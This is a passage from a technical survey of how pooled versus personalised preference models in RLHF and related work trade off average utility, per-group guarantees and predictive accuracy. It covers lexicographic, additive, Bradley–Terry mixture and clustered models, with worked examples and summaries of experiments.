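The earlier theorem by Xiao and colleagues about pairs with a single label is another possible explanation of why RLHF works in practice, but it concerns majorities rather than average utility.

A simpler reason for good results may be that β is often small. At β = 1, the pooled fit always delivers at least 85% of the best average utility if nothing limits how far training can go. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which people choose the worst option over the best in 1% of comparisons. The unavoidable factor is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. But β must be large enough to represent the strongest preference of any agent. Carla's 10-unit preference in the earlier example would require a β of at least 10 with utilities scaled from 0 to 1, even if everyone else were nearly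 indifferent.

The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. If we take the population with averages of 0.199 and 0.080, halve every utility, add 0.5, and double β to 10, every agent makes exactly the same choices as before, but the averages become 0.599 and 0.540, and the ratio falls from about 2.5 to 1.1. Such a shift changes the distortion without changing the ranking by average utility. A bound of 2.5 is therefore meaningful only if zero has a definite meaning, such as a response with no value to the user, and if there is a common unit of utility.

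A large ratio can come with a small absolute loss. If the majority's utility in the same population is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and we adjust the minority's share to keep the win rates level, the ratio is 2.53 but the averages are only 0.025 and 0.010, a difference of 1.5% of the full utility scale. Halpern and colleagues also define distortion for a given set of win rates, counting only populations that could have produced them. This version is more useful to an analyst who already has data, because lopsided win rates can rule out the worst populations.

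### Guarantees for each group

A lottery over responses can have good average utility and still serve some groups badly. If half the users value only response a and half value only response b, every lottery over the two gives an average utility of one half. This includes the lottery that always picks a, which gives the second group nothing. A chatbot that knows which group a user belongs to could give each user their favourite response.

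*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list that the developer chooses in advance. The groups may overlap, so the developer can't just train a separate policy for each one. A retired coffee expert, for example, belongs to two groups but can receive only one policy. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would mean training up to 2^K policies for K groups, many of them on hardly any data.

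Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. A user receives a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. After each comparison, it updates the lotteries and weights according to how well they would have done against the current mixture. With enough data, no fixed lottery beats the resulting policy by more than a small margin in any group. Applying the lemma within each group then gives a distortion of at most L/ℓ in every group simultaneously, relative to that group's best single lottery. The data required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

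The bound improves when a group's members want similar things. If they all share a favourite response and the drift limit allows the policy to choose it every time, distortion approaches 1. Knowing a user's group therefore helps most when it predicts their preferences.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 participants in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They treated rescaled ratings as utilities and gave the algorithm one simulated comparison per person in the training data. They then used other people's ratings to measure distortion in six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table gives the average distortion in the worst-off group of each run.

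| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |
| The groupwise algorithm with only one group, everyone | 1.25 |
| No training: a random coffee | 1.12 |

Both methods that gave everyone the same lottery raised average utility compared with a random coffee, but lowered it for several groups. Under both methods, the worst-off group would have done better with no training.

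These simulated choices followed the ratings without noise, so L/ℓ is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. With noisy choices at β = 4, the figures were 1.09 for groupwise learning and 1.27 for Nash learning. The guarantee for groupwise learning at this β is 2.07, so its actual loss was far below the worst case. When choices were much noisier, at β = 1 or less, the version of groupwise learning that compared randomly chosen pairs did slightly worse than picking a coffee at random.

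In a second test, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue as each one. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for groupwise learning and 1.36 for Nash learning. Picking an answer at random did much worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. Groupwise learning might have a smaller advantage for groups that a developer picked without such information. The drift limit kept every policy fairly close to a random choice, which restricted how badly any method could do. Measuring the distortions also required assuming that everyone's ratings are on a common scale.

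## Why a joint model can be less accurate than individual ones

An analyst can evaluate a joint model by how many of the agents' own choices it predicts, as well as by average utility. If each agent supplies enough data, individual models usually predict more of these choices, for two reasons.

When two agents rank a pair of options differently, any single ranking contradicts one of them. This causes disagreement loss. A joint model can also lose accuracy through misfit, which arises when the best ranking for the group lies outside the model class, even though every agent's own ranking lies inside it. A richer model class can remove misfit but not disagreement loss.

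### Three lexicographic agents

Lexicographic models show the difference clearly because they are so narrow. *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a vegetarian with a weak stomach, who prefers any vegetarian dish to any non-vegetarian one and considers mildness only when both dishes are vegetarian or neither is. Such models are easy to read, so they are attractive for explaining an expert's decisions. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) applies a version with several ranked reward functions to examples inspired by cancer treatment and organ transplantation.

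Suppose options have three yes-or-no attributes, X, Y and Z, which gives eight options and 28 pairs. 011 denotes the option with "no" on X and "yes" on Y and Z. Three agents all prefer "yes" to "no" on every attribute, but they differ on which attribute matters most. Agent 1 compares options on X first, breaks ties on Y, and then on Z. Agent 2 uses the order YZX, and agent 3 uses ZXY. Each agent judges every pair once, which gives 84 judgements.

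The agents agree on 19 of the pairs because, in each of these pairs, one option has every "yes" that the other has and at least one more. They split two to one on the remaining nine.

| Pair | Agent 1 (XYZ) | Agent 2 (YZX) | Agent 3 (ZXY) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 010 | 100 | 010 | 100 | 100 |
| 010 or 001 | 010 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 001 or 100 | 100 | 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 110 or 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 | 110 |
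| 101 or 011 | 101 | 011 | 101 | 101 |
| 011 or 110 | 110 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 or 011 | 100 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 010 or 101 | 101 | 010 | 101 | 101 |
| 001 or 110 | 110 | 110 | 001 | 110 |

Three lexicographic models, one for each agent, predict all 84 judgements. A joint model that gives the majority's answer on each pair contradicts one agent on each of the nine split pairs, so it predicts 75.

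No ranking can follow all these majorities, because they contain two cycles. Option 100 beats 010, which beats 001, which beats 100, and the three options with two "yes" attributes form a similar cycle. A ranking has to go against the majority at least once in each cycle, and each time it matches one agent's judgement instead of two. The best single ranking therefore matches 73 judgements.

The best lexicographic model matches only 72 judgements. In the last three rows of the table, the majority always prefers the option with two "yes" attributes to the option with one. A lexicographic model that puts X first must instead rank 100 above 011, because only 100 has X. A model that puts Y or Z first makes the same mistake on a different pair. Of the 12 judgements lost, 11 are therefore due to disagreement among the agents, and one is due to the lexicographic model's inability to represent the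 majority's preferences.

A loss of one judgement in 84 is small, but the size of the loss depends on which pairs the data contain. If the agents judge only the pairs in the last three rows, individual models match all nine judgements, the best ranking matches six and the best lexicographic model matches five. A joint model can also disagree with a larger share of the agents on a single pair. Suppose ten agents each put a different attribute first, and they compare an option that has only attribute X with an option that has the other nine. Nine agents prefer the option with nine attributes, but a joint lexicographic model with X at the top predicts the opposite, which matches only the remaining agent.

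Pooling also makes the best model harder to find. When some lexicographic model fits all the data, as it does for a single consistent agent, a greedy algorithm by Schmitt and Martignon will find one. At each step it chooses the attribute that contradicts the fewest remaining judgements. When no model fits all the data, as happens when agents have opposed preferences, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The greedy algorithm still succeeds in the three-agent example. Each attribute contradicts ten judgements if it comes first, so the algorithm may start with X. It then picks Y, which contradicts two of the remaining judgements, over Z, which contradicts four. The total of 12 errors is the lowest possible. With more attributes and agents, a greedy search could add errors beyond those caused by disagreement or misfit.

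### Which model classes remove the misfit

An additive model scores an option by adding the weights of the attributes it has. Additive models can represent every lexicographic model. For example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce agent 1's preferences exactly. They can also represent a ranking that is best for the group. With weights of 4, 3 and 2 for X, Y and Z, option 011 scores 5 and option 100 scores 4. This model matches 73 judgements and has no misfit.

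Another way to extend lexicographic models is to let the order of the attributes depend on the options. In *Learning various classes of models of lexicographic orderings*, Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues describe a shopper who prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, the shopper cares most about colour and prefers yellow to black. Among desktops, the shopper cares more about the type of disc drive than about colour, and prefers black to yellow. A tree with a different branch for each type of computer can represent these preferences.

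Conditional trees of this kind are far more flexible than ordinary lexicographic models, but the best one for this group matches 72 judgements, the same number as the best ordinary lexicographic model. Every tree ranks all options with the preferred value of its top attribute above all options without it. The group's four best options are 111, 110, 101 and 011, and no attribute has the same value in all four.

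Ranked preference formulas avoid this restriction. *Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives* (Huelsman, 2024) defines them as a list of logical formulas in which an option's rank is the position of the first formula it satisfies. For example, the list "X and Y and Z", "X and Y", "X and Z", "Y and Z", "X", "Y", "Z", "anything" gives one of the best rankings for the three agents. With enough formulas, a list can represent any ranking of options with yes-or-no attributes, because each option can have its own formula.

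The table compares the classes, with the VC dimension again indicating how much data each one needs.

| Model class | Strict rankings it can represent, out of 40,320 | VC dimension | Most judgements matched, out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic models | 48 | 3 | 72 |
| Conditional lexicographic trees | 1,536 | 7 | 72 |
| Additive models | 96 | 3 | 73 |
| Ranked preference formulas | 40,320 | 7 | 73 |

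A model class's flexibility thus doesn't reliably predict how well it will suit a group. Additive models can represent only twice as many rankings as lexicographic models and have the same VC dimension, but some of the additional rankings suit this group better. Conditional trees can represent 32 times as many rankings as lexicographic models, but the additional ones are no better for this group.

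More flexible models can need more training data, and this difference grows steeply with the number of attributes. For n yes-or-no attributes, the VC dimension is n for ordinary lexicographic models and 2ⁿ − 1 for conditional trees, or 10 and 1,023 when n is 10. This matters more for individual models, since each has only one agent's data. But the VC dimension describes a worst case. Booth and colleagues point out that decision trees, a standard classification tool, work well in practice despite having a VC dimension of similar size.

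Richer models can also be harder to use after fitting. Huelsman considers listings that leave out some attributes, such as online advertisements for used cameras. With a lexicographic model, an algorithm can go through the attributes one at a time to check whether one camera could turn out better than another once the missing details are known. With ranked formulas, the same problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

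None of these classes matches more than 73 judgements, because each describes a single ranking. A model that takes both options as input and predicts the winner directly can match the majority on every pair in both cycles, for a total of 75 judgements. However, it doesn't produce a ranking, and it still mispredicts nine judgements. Predicting those as well requires information about which agent is choosing.

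### Comparisons of model classes

Huelsman and Truszczynski (2021), in *The Role of Model Selection in Preference Learning*, compared lexicographic models, preference formulas, ranked sets of such formulas, and neural networks to find out which would work for agents with many different kinds of preference order. Ranked sets of formulas and neural networks showed the most promise as general representations, both for single agents and for the consensus preferences of a group.

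This agrees with the three-agent example, in which a narrow class does not fit the group's preferences but ranked formulas do. But the same two representations also did well for single agents, so the advantage of a rich class does not come only from pooling. One person's preferences may not be lexicographic either. A model can also capture a group's consensus without predicting its members' preferences well.

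Other researchers have combined many simple models instead of fitting one complicated model. Liu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes*, used preference data from twelve public classification datasets. With 250 training comparisons, a single lexicographic tree fitted by a greedy algorithm correctly predicted more than 85% of the test comparisons on six datasets, and 95.5% on a dataset about wine. They also built forests by training many trees on small random samples of the data and combining their votes on each pair of options. The forests were generally more accurate than single trees.

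The three agents' lexicographic models form a small forest of this kind, and their votes match 75 judgements, more than any single ranking can. A vote among lexicographic models can therefore represent preferences that no single lexicographic model can. This may explain part of the forests' advantage in the experiments. Averaging over many trees probably also helps by reducing overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data. Liu and Truszczynski modelled one preference order at a time, so their results do not measure how well a forest handles disagreement between people.

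The same caution applies to the later finding in *Voting-based ensemble learning for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains* (Liu and Truszczynski, 2019) that the choice of voting rule had no major effect on the order a forest produces. Trees that learn from one agent's choices probably agree on most pairs, so that different rules produce similar orders. The choice of rule matters far more for a group of people with opposed preferences, as the example of five voters and three colours showed.

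Yaman and colleagues also used votes to represent a single agent. When the data left several lexicographic models possible, they let a sample of those models vote, or let attributes of equal importance vote. These methods did better than more than half of the single models that an algorithm could have picked. When attributes are equally important, the attribute vote ranks options by how many "yes" attributes they have. With X, Y and Z, for example, it prefers 011 to 100 by two to one. This ranking corrects the misfit in the three-agent example but leaves the options in each cycle tied. However, Yaman and colleagues assumed that the observations had no noise apart from arbitrary choices between tied options. Given enough observations of one such agent, the method finds the right order for the attributes that matter. More data does not settle the order for pooled judgements, because agents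 with different orders keep contradicting one another.

### When aggregation leaves the model class

A model class is closed under an aggregation rule if applying the rule to members of the class always produces another member. Closure is different from expressive power. *Relating Preference Languages By Their Expressive Power* (Huelsman and Truszczynski, 2022) compares representations by the preference orders each can express. Conditional trees are more expressive than ordinary lexicographic models, but neither class is closed under pairwise majority, even when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

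Lexicographic models are closed under pairwise majority if the number of agents is odd and they all rank the attributes in the same order. Every agent then compares any two options on the same attribute, the first one on which they differ, and the option with the majority's favourite value wins. The group's ranking is therefore also lexicographic, with the shared order of attributes and the most popular value of each.

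This holds however much the agents disagree about the values. Suppose all three agents use the order XYZ, but agent 1 prefers "no" only on X, agent 2 only on Y, and agent 3 only on Z. They split two to one on all 28 pairs. The joint model that uses the same order and ranks "yes" above "no" on every attribute agrees with the majority on every pair, so it has no misfit, but it matches only 56 of the 84 judgements. In the earlier example, the joint model had some misfit and matched 72. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model class is too narrow.

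The sum of additive models is also an additive model. In the first example, the agents' weights for X, Y and Z can be (4, 2, 1), (1, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 4). Adding them gives each attribute a weight of 7, so the summed model again ranks options by their number of "yes" attributes. As before, the sum depends on the agents' scales. Multiplying agent 1's weights by 100 changes the totals to 403, 205 and 106, which makes the group's ranking identical to agent 1's.

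The additive class is not closed under majority voting. Suppose options a, b and c each have one unit of a different feature, and option m is a blend with a third of each. Three agents give the options these utilities:

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| m | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three agents have additive preferences, so each values the blend m at the average of a, b and c. m beats every other option by two votes to one, because each agent prefers it to all but their favorite of a, b and c. The majority votes contain no cycle and rank the options m, a, b, c. But no additive model can rank m strictly first, because an average cannot exceed all the numbers that go into it. Following the majorities would require a model class that allows features to interact, such as a neural network or a separate score for every option.

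### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

A Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each option can represent any strict ranking, so it has no misfit of the kind that affects lexicographic models. Its restriction concerns win rates. Since score gaps are log-odds, any three options must satisfy

odds(c over a) = odds(b over a) × odds(c over b)

The model can fit any win rate between two options, but with three options, it can fit only win rates that satisfy a certain condition. Ten options have 45 pairwise win rates, and the model has only nine independent score gaps to fit them.

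Individual agents can satisfy this condition even when their pooled choices do not. Shirali and colleagues prove this with two equally common types of agent, whose scores for a, b and c are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). In the pooled data, b beats a 73.1% of the time, c beats b 80.6% of the time, and c beats a 91.7% of the time. The corresponding odds are 2.72, 4.15 and 11.00, but the Bradley–Terry model requires the third to equal the product of the first two, which is 11.29. They differ because pooling averages probabilities, while the model adds differences in log-odds. Averaging the agents' scores would give another Bradley–Terry model, but pooling their choices may not.

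The misfit here is tiny. A model that reproduced the first two win rates would predict 91.9% for c over a instead of 91.7%. The misfit was much larger for the five voters and three colours, where the fitted model put red first, although putting blue first would have matched 11 of the 15 choices instead of 10. Some Bradley–Terry scores put blue first, but the fitting procedure did not select them because they fit the win rates worse overall.

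When no model in the class matches the data, the ranking can depend on how the closest model is defined, even if the class and the data stay the same. Maximum likelihood ranks options by their average win rate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes an alternative that minimises the squared errors in the log-odds, with equal weight on every pair. Each option's score is then proportional to its average log-odds against the others. Suppose 70% of agents rank three options *bac*, 29% rank them *acb* and 1% rank them *cab*. Option b wins 70% of its comparisons with each alternative, while option a wins 30% against b and 99% against c. Maximum likelihood puts b first because its average win rate is 70%, compared with 64.5% for a. The squared-error method puts a first because its average log-odds are 1.87, compared with 0.85 for b. The methods disagree because the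 difference between a 70% and a 99% win rate is large on the log-odds scale.

The likelihood also provides an exact way to separate misfit from disagreement. Let pᵢ be agent i's chance of choosing a over b, p̄ the average of these chances, and q the joint model's prediction. If all the agents judge the pair equally often, the joint model's expected loss is

average of H(pᵢ) + average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

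Here H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy term is noise, the loss that remains even if the model predicts each agent's exact probabilities. The middle term is disagreement, and the last term is misfit. The colour example has no noise because every voter has a fixed ranking. Averaged over the three pairs, the disagreement term is 0.449 and the misfit term is 0.111, so misfit causes only about a fifth of the joint model's loss.

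Misfit can be zero even when the agents disagree strongly. In the earlier example with three summary lengths, a Bradley–Terry model reproduces the pooled win rates perfectly, but it predicts only about 50% of the users' choices correctly. Individual models with the right utilities would predict 81%.

The misfit term depends only on the pooled win rates and the model's predictions, so an analyst can estimate it from anonymous data if the same pairs occur often enough. But separating noise from disagreement takes several answers from each agent. An analyst can also fit a more flexible model to the pooled data. If it predicts new comparisons better than the original model, the original class was probably too narrow. Individual models may still be much more accurate even if the flexible model brings no improvement.

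Even a Bradley–Terry model fitted to one person can't fit that person's choices exactly if they form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that this can happen when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Fitting a separate model to each agent removes the misfit caused by pooling, but not the misfit caused by these cycles.

A mixture model is a natural way to repair the joint model's win rates. With wₕ for the population share of type h and rₕ for its scores, the predicted win rate is

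P(a ≻ b) = Σ wₕ σ(rₕ(a) − rₕ(b))

The pooled choices of two populations with three types each fit a mixture with at most six types. Mixtures are therefore closed under pooling if the analyst doesn't limit the number of types. *MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture for language models because earlier work found that a single reward function systematically underfits diverse preferences, and it lets the types' shares depend on the prompt. Mixtures are more flexible, but *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) calls them "notoriously difficult to analyze".

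Without information about the person choosing, even a mixture model with the correct types predicts individual choices no better than the pooled win rate does. In the summaries example, it predicts a 50.3% chance that an unknown user prefers the medium summary to the short one. Given that the user belongs to type B, it predicts a 5% chance.

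## When pooling improves accuracy, and models between joint and individual

Individual models need plenty of data from each agent. With only a few comparisons, they have high variance, meaning that a new sample of answers would change them a lot, and a single careless answer can change their predictions. A joint model reduces this variance by averaging over everyone's answers, but it has high bias because it makes the same predictions for every agent. More data of the same kind would not correct the resulting errors.

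### How many answers an individual model needs

Suppose a large group of agents compares options a and b. Half of the agents choose a 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 60% of the time. An analyst wants to estimate each agent's own percentage. The pooled estimate is about 70%, which is off by 10 percentage points for every agent, a squared error of 0.01. The alternative is to estimate each agent's percentage from that agent's n answers alone. This estimate is unbiased, but its squared error averages 0.2/n, because the variance of a single answer averages 0.2 across agents. The pooled estimate is therefore more accurate with fewer than 20 answers per agent and less accurate with more than 20.

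In general, pooling wins as long as

n < s²/V

where s² is the average variance of a single answer and V is the variance of the true percentages across agents. If the two halves choose a 90% and 30% of the time, s²/V is 0.15/0.09, or about 1.7, so individual estimates win from the second answer on. Recruiting more agents barely moves the threshold, because it removes noise from the pooled estimate and leaves the bias.

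An analyst can also blend the two estimates. The best blend puts a weight of V/(V + s²/n) on the agent's own share and the rest on the pooled share. The average squared errors in the first example are as follows.

| Answers per agent | Own share | Pooled share | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0080 |
| 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 80 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |

The blend always has a lower error than either extreme, but never less than half the error of the better one. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) proves a similar limit for models trained on data from many users. If the squared differences between users are below roughly 1/n, the best achievable error shrinks as fast as if all users were identical, and if the differences are larger, it shrinks only as fast as if the users had nothing in common. To do much better than both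 extremes, an analyst has to make assumptions about how the agents differ.

The number of answers at which individual models become more accurate than the joint one also depends on the size of the model. In a linear model with d weights, both this number and the noise in an individual fit grow in proportion to d. If a model of one pair of options needs 20 answers, a model with 1,000 weights might need 20,000.

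*Borrowing Strength Across Stores* (2026) studies the same trade-off in simulated retail data, where each store corresponds to an agent. With ten stores and 50 training observations per store, pooling reduces noise when the stores' customers are similar but gives misleading results when they are very different. A second set of simulations raises the number of observations per store from 30 to 500 to show how the benefit of borrowing information from other stores declines.

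Using other people's models to help predict a person's choices can improve accuracy even when each person supplies a lot of data. In *Learning Design Preferences through Design Feature Extraction and Weighted Ensemble*, Shin, Lee and Kang (2024) asked 297 people in the US to rank pictures of car wheels, which gave about 180 training comparisons per person. Individual models correctly predicted 61.5% of test choices on average. Accuracy rose to 64.75% when the researchers combined each person's model with those of the 100 people whose predicted tastes were most similar, using weights fitted to that person's choices.

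A single model for everyone scored exactly 50%, the level of chance. Shin and colleagues conclude that predicting a common preference for wheels is meaningless. However, the model got the same score with both image encoders they tried, which suggests that it may have failed to train. The 180 comparisons also contain less information than 180 separate answers would, since they come from 12 rankings of six wheels each.

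### A shared score with individual deviations

One way to build the blend into a model is to give each agent a personal adjustment to a common score. In Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, the Bradley–Terry version gives the chance that agent u chooses i over j as

σ(s(i) − s(j) + δᵤ(i) − δᵤ(j) + γᵤ)

Here s is the shared score, δᵤ is the agent's deviation from it, and γᵤ is the agent's tendency to click on one side of the screen. The model can therefore treat an annotator who clicks out of boredom differently from one with unusual tastes.

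The model would fit the noise if every agent had a free deviation. Xu and colleagues assume that most deviations are zero and fit the model gradually. The algorithm starts with only the shared score, then adds deviations, usually beginning with the agents who differ most from the rest, and would eventually give every agent a personal ranking. The researchers use held-out comparisons to decide when to stop.

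The researchers tested the model on 100 simulated users who each made between 50 and 200 comparisons. On comparisons involving at least one new item, its error rate was 18%, compared with 31% for the best of seven joint models. On film ratings from the MovieLens website, the error rates were 33% and 42% respectively. The researchers also used the film ratings to estimate how 21 occupational groups deviated from the common taste, and found that farmers, tradespeople and artists differed most.

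These results show that ignoring the deviations reduces accuracy. They provide little evidence about the value of the shared score, because the researchers did not test fully separate individual models. The researchers also designed the simulation so that almost every user had a real deviation.

### Shared features with individual weights

Deviations from a common score work best when most agents roughly agree. If half the agents want long summaries and half want short ones, the shared score does not reflect length, and each agent's deviation has to capture that agent's entire length preference. Both halves still provide evidence that length matters, which a model can use if agents share a set of features and each has their own weights.

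Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse such a model for chatbots in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. A language model turns each response into a list of d numbers. A function learned from everyone's comparisons compresses this list into k features, where k is much smaller than d, and each agent's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights specific to that agent. With 500 agents, d = 1,000 and k = 10, separate linear models would have 500,000 weights, or 1,000 per agent. If the compression is linear, the shared model has 10,000 weights for the features and 5,000 for the agents, or 30 per agent.

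The main guarantee concerns the expected reward that an agent loses because training used estimated preferences instead of the true ones. Up to constants and a regularisation term, Park and colleagues prove that with high probability the loss for every one of N agents with n comparisons each is at most

C √( k log M / (Nn) + (k + log N) / n )

C is smaller when the data cover the kinds of response that a good policy would give, and M measures the size of the model class. The first term is the error from learning the features, and it has the total number of comparisons, Nn, in the denominator, so other agents' data help reduce it. The second term is the error from learning one agent's weights, and only that agent's own comparisons reduce it.

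They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times √(k/n), however many other agents there are. To halve this part of the loss, each agent has to supply four times as many comparisons. For linear features, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √k.

A new agent can reuse the features and learn only k weights, with a similar guarantee. This requires every agent's reward to be a weighted sum of the same k features, and the original agents' weights to vary in all k directions. For example, if none of the original annotators cared about humour, their comparisons would not teach the model to measure it, and the model would poorly predict the preferences of a later user who did.

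Later work changes what the agents share. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) also uses known characteristics of the people giving feedback. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to low-rank adaptation, which uses less compute to fine-tune a language model by training small additional matrices.

### Clusters of similar agents

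A developer who can't maintain a model for every agent can train one for each of K clusters of agents. The fitting procedure alternates between assigning each agent to the cluster whose model makes that agent's answers most probable and refitting each cluster's model to its members' answers. Setting K = 1 gives the joint model, and using one cluster per agent gives individual models.

Park and colleagues' bound for this method has a noise term that grows with K and a bias term that shrinks as the members of each cluster become more alike. The noise term falls only with the fourth root of n, the number of comparisons per agent, so halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons. The slower rate comes partly from the proof, which has to allow for every possible assignment of agents to clusters.

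They tested both designs on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using the five most active annotators. With Llama 3 8B, a model with individual weights and a model with two clusters both predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single reward model. The improvement required training part of the language model to produce better features, and versions that trained only the final layer did worse. However, each annotator supplied 5,373 training comparisons, so the experiment does not show how the methods perform when data are scarce, which is when pooling should help most.

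### Pooled, clustered and individual models for robots

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, compared the whole range of designs with little data per user. They simulated 30 users and four walking or running robots. The users weighted three qualities differently from one another, such as energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait, and labelled short clips of movement as good or bad. Users labelled 50 clips for Hopper and Walker2d, and 100 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

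The proposed method, PREC, learns features of movement from all the clips without labels, then fits two, three or five clusters of users. When it refits a cluster's model, it gives users outside the cluster a weight of 0.05, which keeps small clusters from fitting noise. The baselines were two pooled models, separate individual models, and two user-conditioned models, each a single model that takes a learned description of the user as input.

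Kim and colleagues trained robot policies on each method's rewards and measured the users' utilitarian welfare, Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) and egalitarian welfare, which they calculated as the average for the worst-off 30% of users instead of the minimum. With noiseless labels, PREC with three or five clusters scored highest on all three measures for all four robots. This pattern largely held when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

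The table gives PREC's welfare, averaged over the versions with two, three and five clusters. The figures in brackets are for a version without the pretrained features and the 0.05 weight.

| Robot | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 (0.786) | 0.574 (0.555) | 0.785 (0.773) |
| Ant | 0.468 (0.413) | 0.165 (0.132) | 0.427 (0.421) |
| Hopper | 0.766 (0.680) | 0.585 (0.564) | 0.753 (0.672) |
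| Walker2d | 0.577 (0.482) | 0.481 (0.188) | 0.572 (0.447) |

The two components helped a good deal on Walker2d, especially for the worst-off users, but very little on HalfCheetah. At least one of the bracketed figures for Ant must be wrong, because the geometric mean (0.421) cannot exceed the average (0.413).

In a separate test with 50 labels per user, PREC, which fits the clusters and the models together, grouped users better than fitting a model to each user first and then grouping users with similar predictions. On a scale where 1 means that a group's members have true tastes close together and far from those of other groups, PREC scored 0.54 for five clusters and the two-step approach scored 0.12. The individual models were too noisy to show reliably which users were alike.

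For Hopper, the researchers also varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500. PREC did much better than the pooled and individual models with 10 to 50 labels. Individual models improved steadily and had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare at 500 labels, consistent with the bias–variance calculation. The pooled model was among the best on egalitarian welfare when labels were few, but it got sharply worse between 100 and 500, possibly because more data made it follow the most common tastes more closely.

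The simulated users suited these methods unusually well. They all cared about the same three qualities, and their utilities had a common scale.

Accurate reward models may still leave some users badly served. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, found that reinforcement learning optimises some users' reward models much better than others'. They therefore also pool the training, using a policy trained for one user to initialise training for another whose reward is harder to optimise. With 12 simulated users and noiseless labels, average satisfaction on one HalfCheetah task was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative.

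### Virtual democracy

Personal predictions are also useful when the group has to make a single decision. Virtual democracy is a method for automating many such decisions. The analyst learns a preference model for each voter. For every new decision, the models predict how the voters would rank the alternatives, and a voting rule turns these predictions into a choice. Researchers have built trial systems for self-driving cars, kidney exchanges and food donations.

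Some of these systems average the voters' model weights into a single model as a shortcut. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) instead kept the models separate and compared their votes with the choices of a joint model, using the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars. Each respondent had answered only 13 comparisons, too few for an accurate individual model, so they fitted one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 samples. They trained the joint model on 100 samples from each country.

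The researchers then generated 100 decisions with 100 alternatives each, choosing alternatives on which the countries disagreed. Each country's approval went to the alternative its model ranked highest, and approval voting selected the alternative with the most approvals. The combined model ranked the same alternative highest in 84% of the decisions. Average satisfaction and inequality between countries were almost identical under the two methods. Proportional voting rules, which aim to give each group of voters its share of the decisions, produced less inequality.

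Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on equal amounts of data from each country behaved much more like a vote in which the largest bloc wins than like a roughly proportional merger of the countries' views, which they had considered possible. The theory does not guarantee that a pooled model will match such a vote, because even a pooled fit with free scores follows the Borda ranking, not a count of first choices.

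The 84% figure applies to decisions selected for disagreement. When the researchers sampled alternatives at random, the countries usually had very similar preferences, so the choice of method would have mattered less. Each country model is also a joint model of its own residents. Fitting models by country reduces noise, but it hides minorities within countries. A country with few respondents also has the same vote as one with many.

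### Personal models and shared decisions

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a chatbot trained on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training favours directness for everyone. If preferences also split 60–40 on formality and on length, and the three splits are independent, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three.

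Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, and says personalisation helps minorities without making anyone else worse off. That is true only if the personal models are accurate. A user who has given five answers may be better off with the pooled model, even if their tastes are somewhat unusual. Combining a universal reward with a user-specific one reduces this risk, because the model can rely mostly on the universal part until the user has supplied enough data.

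A personal model that has learned a user's values and weaknesses could also manipulate that user more effectively, or show them only what they already believe. Critics add that if everyone gets a different chatbot, nobody can hold the developer to a common standard. In response, Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, in which style, tone and level of detail can vary between users, while factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall between these two groups and need safeguards.

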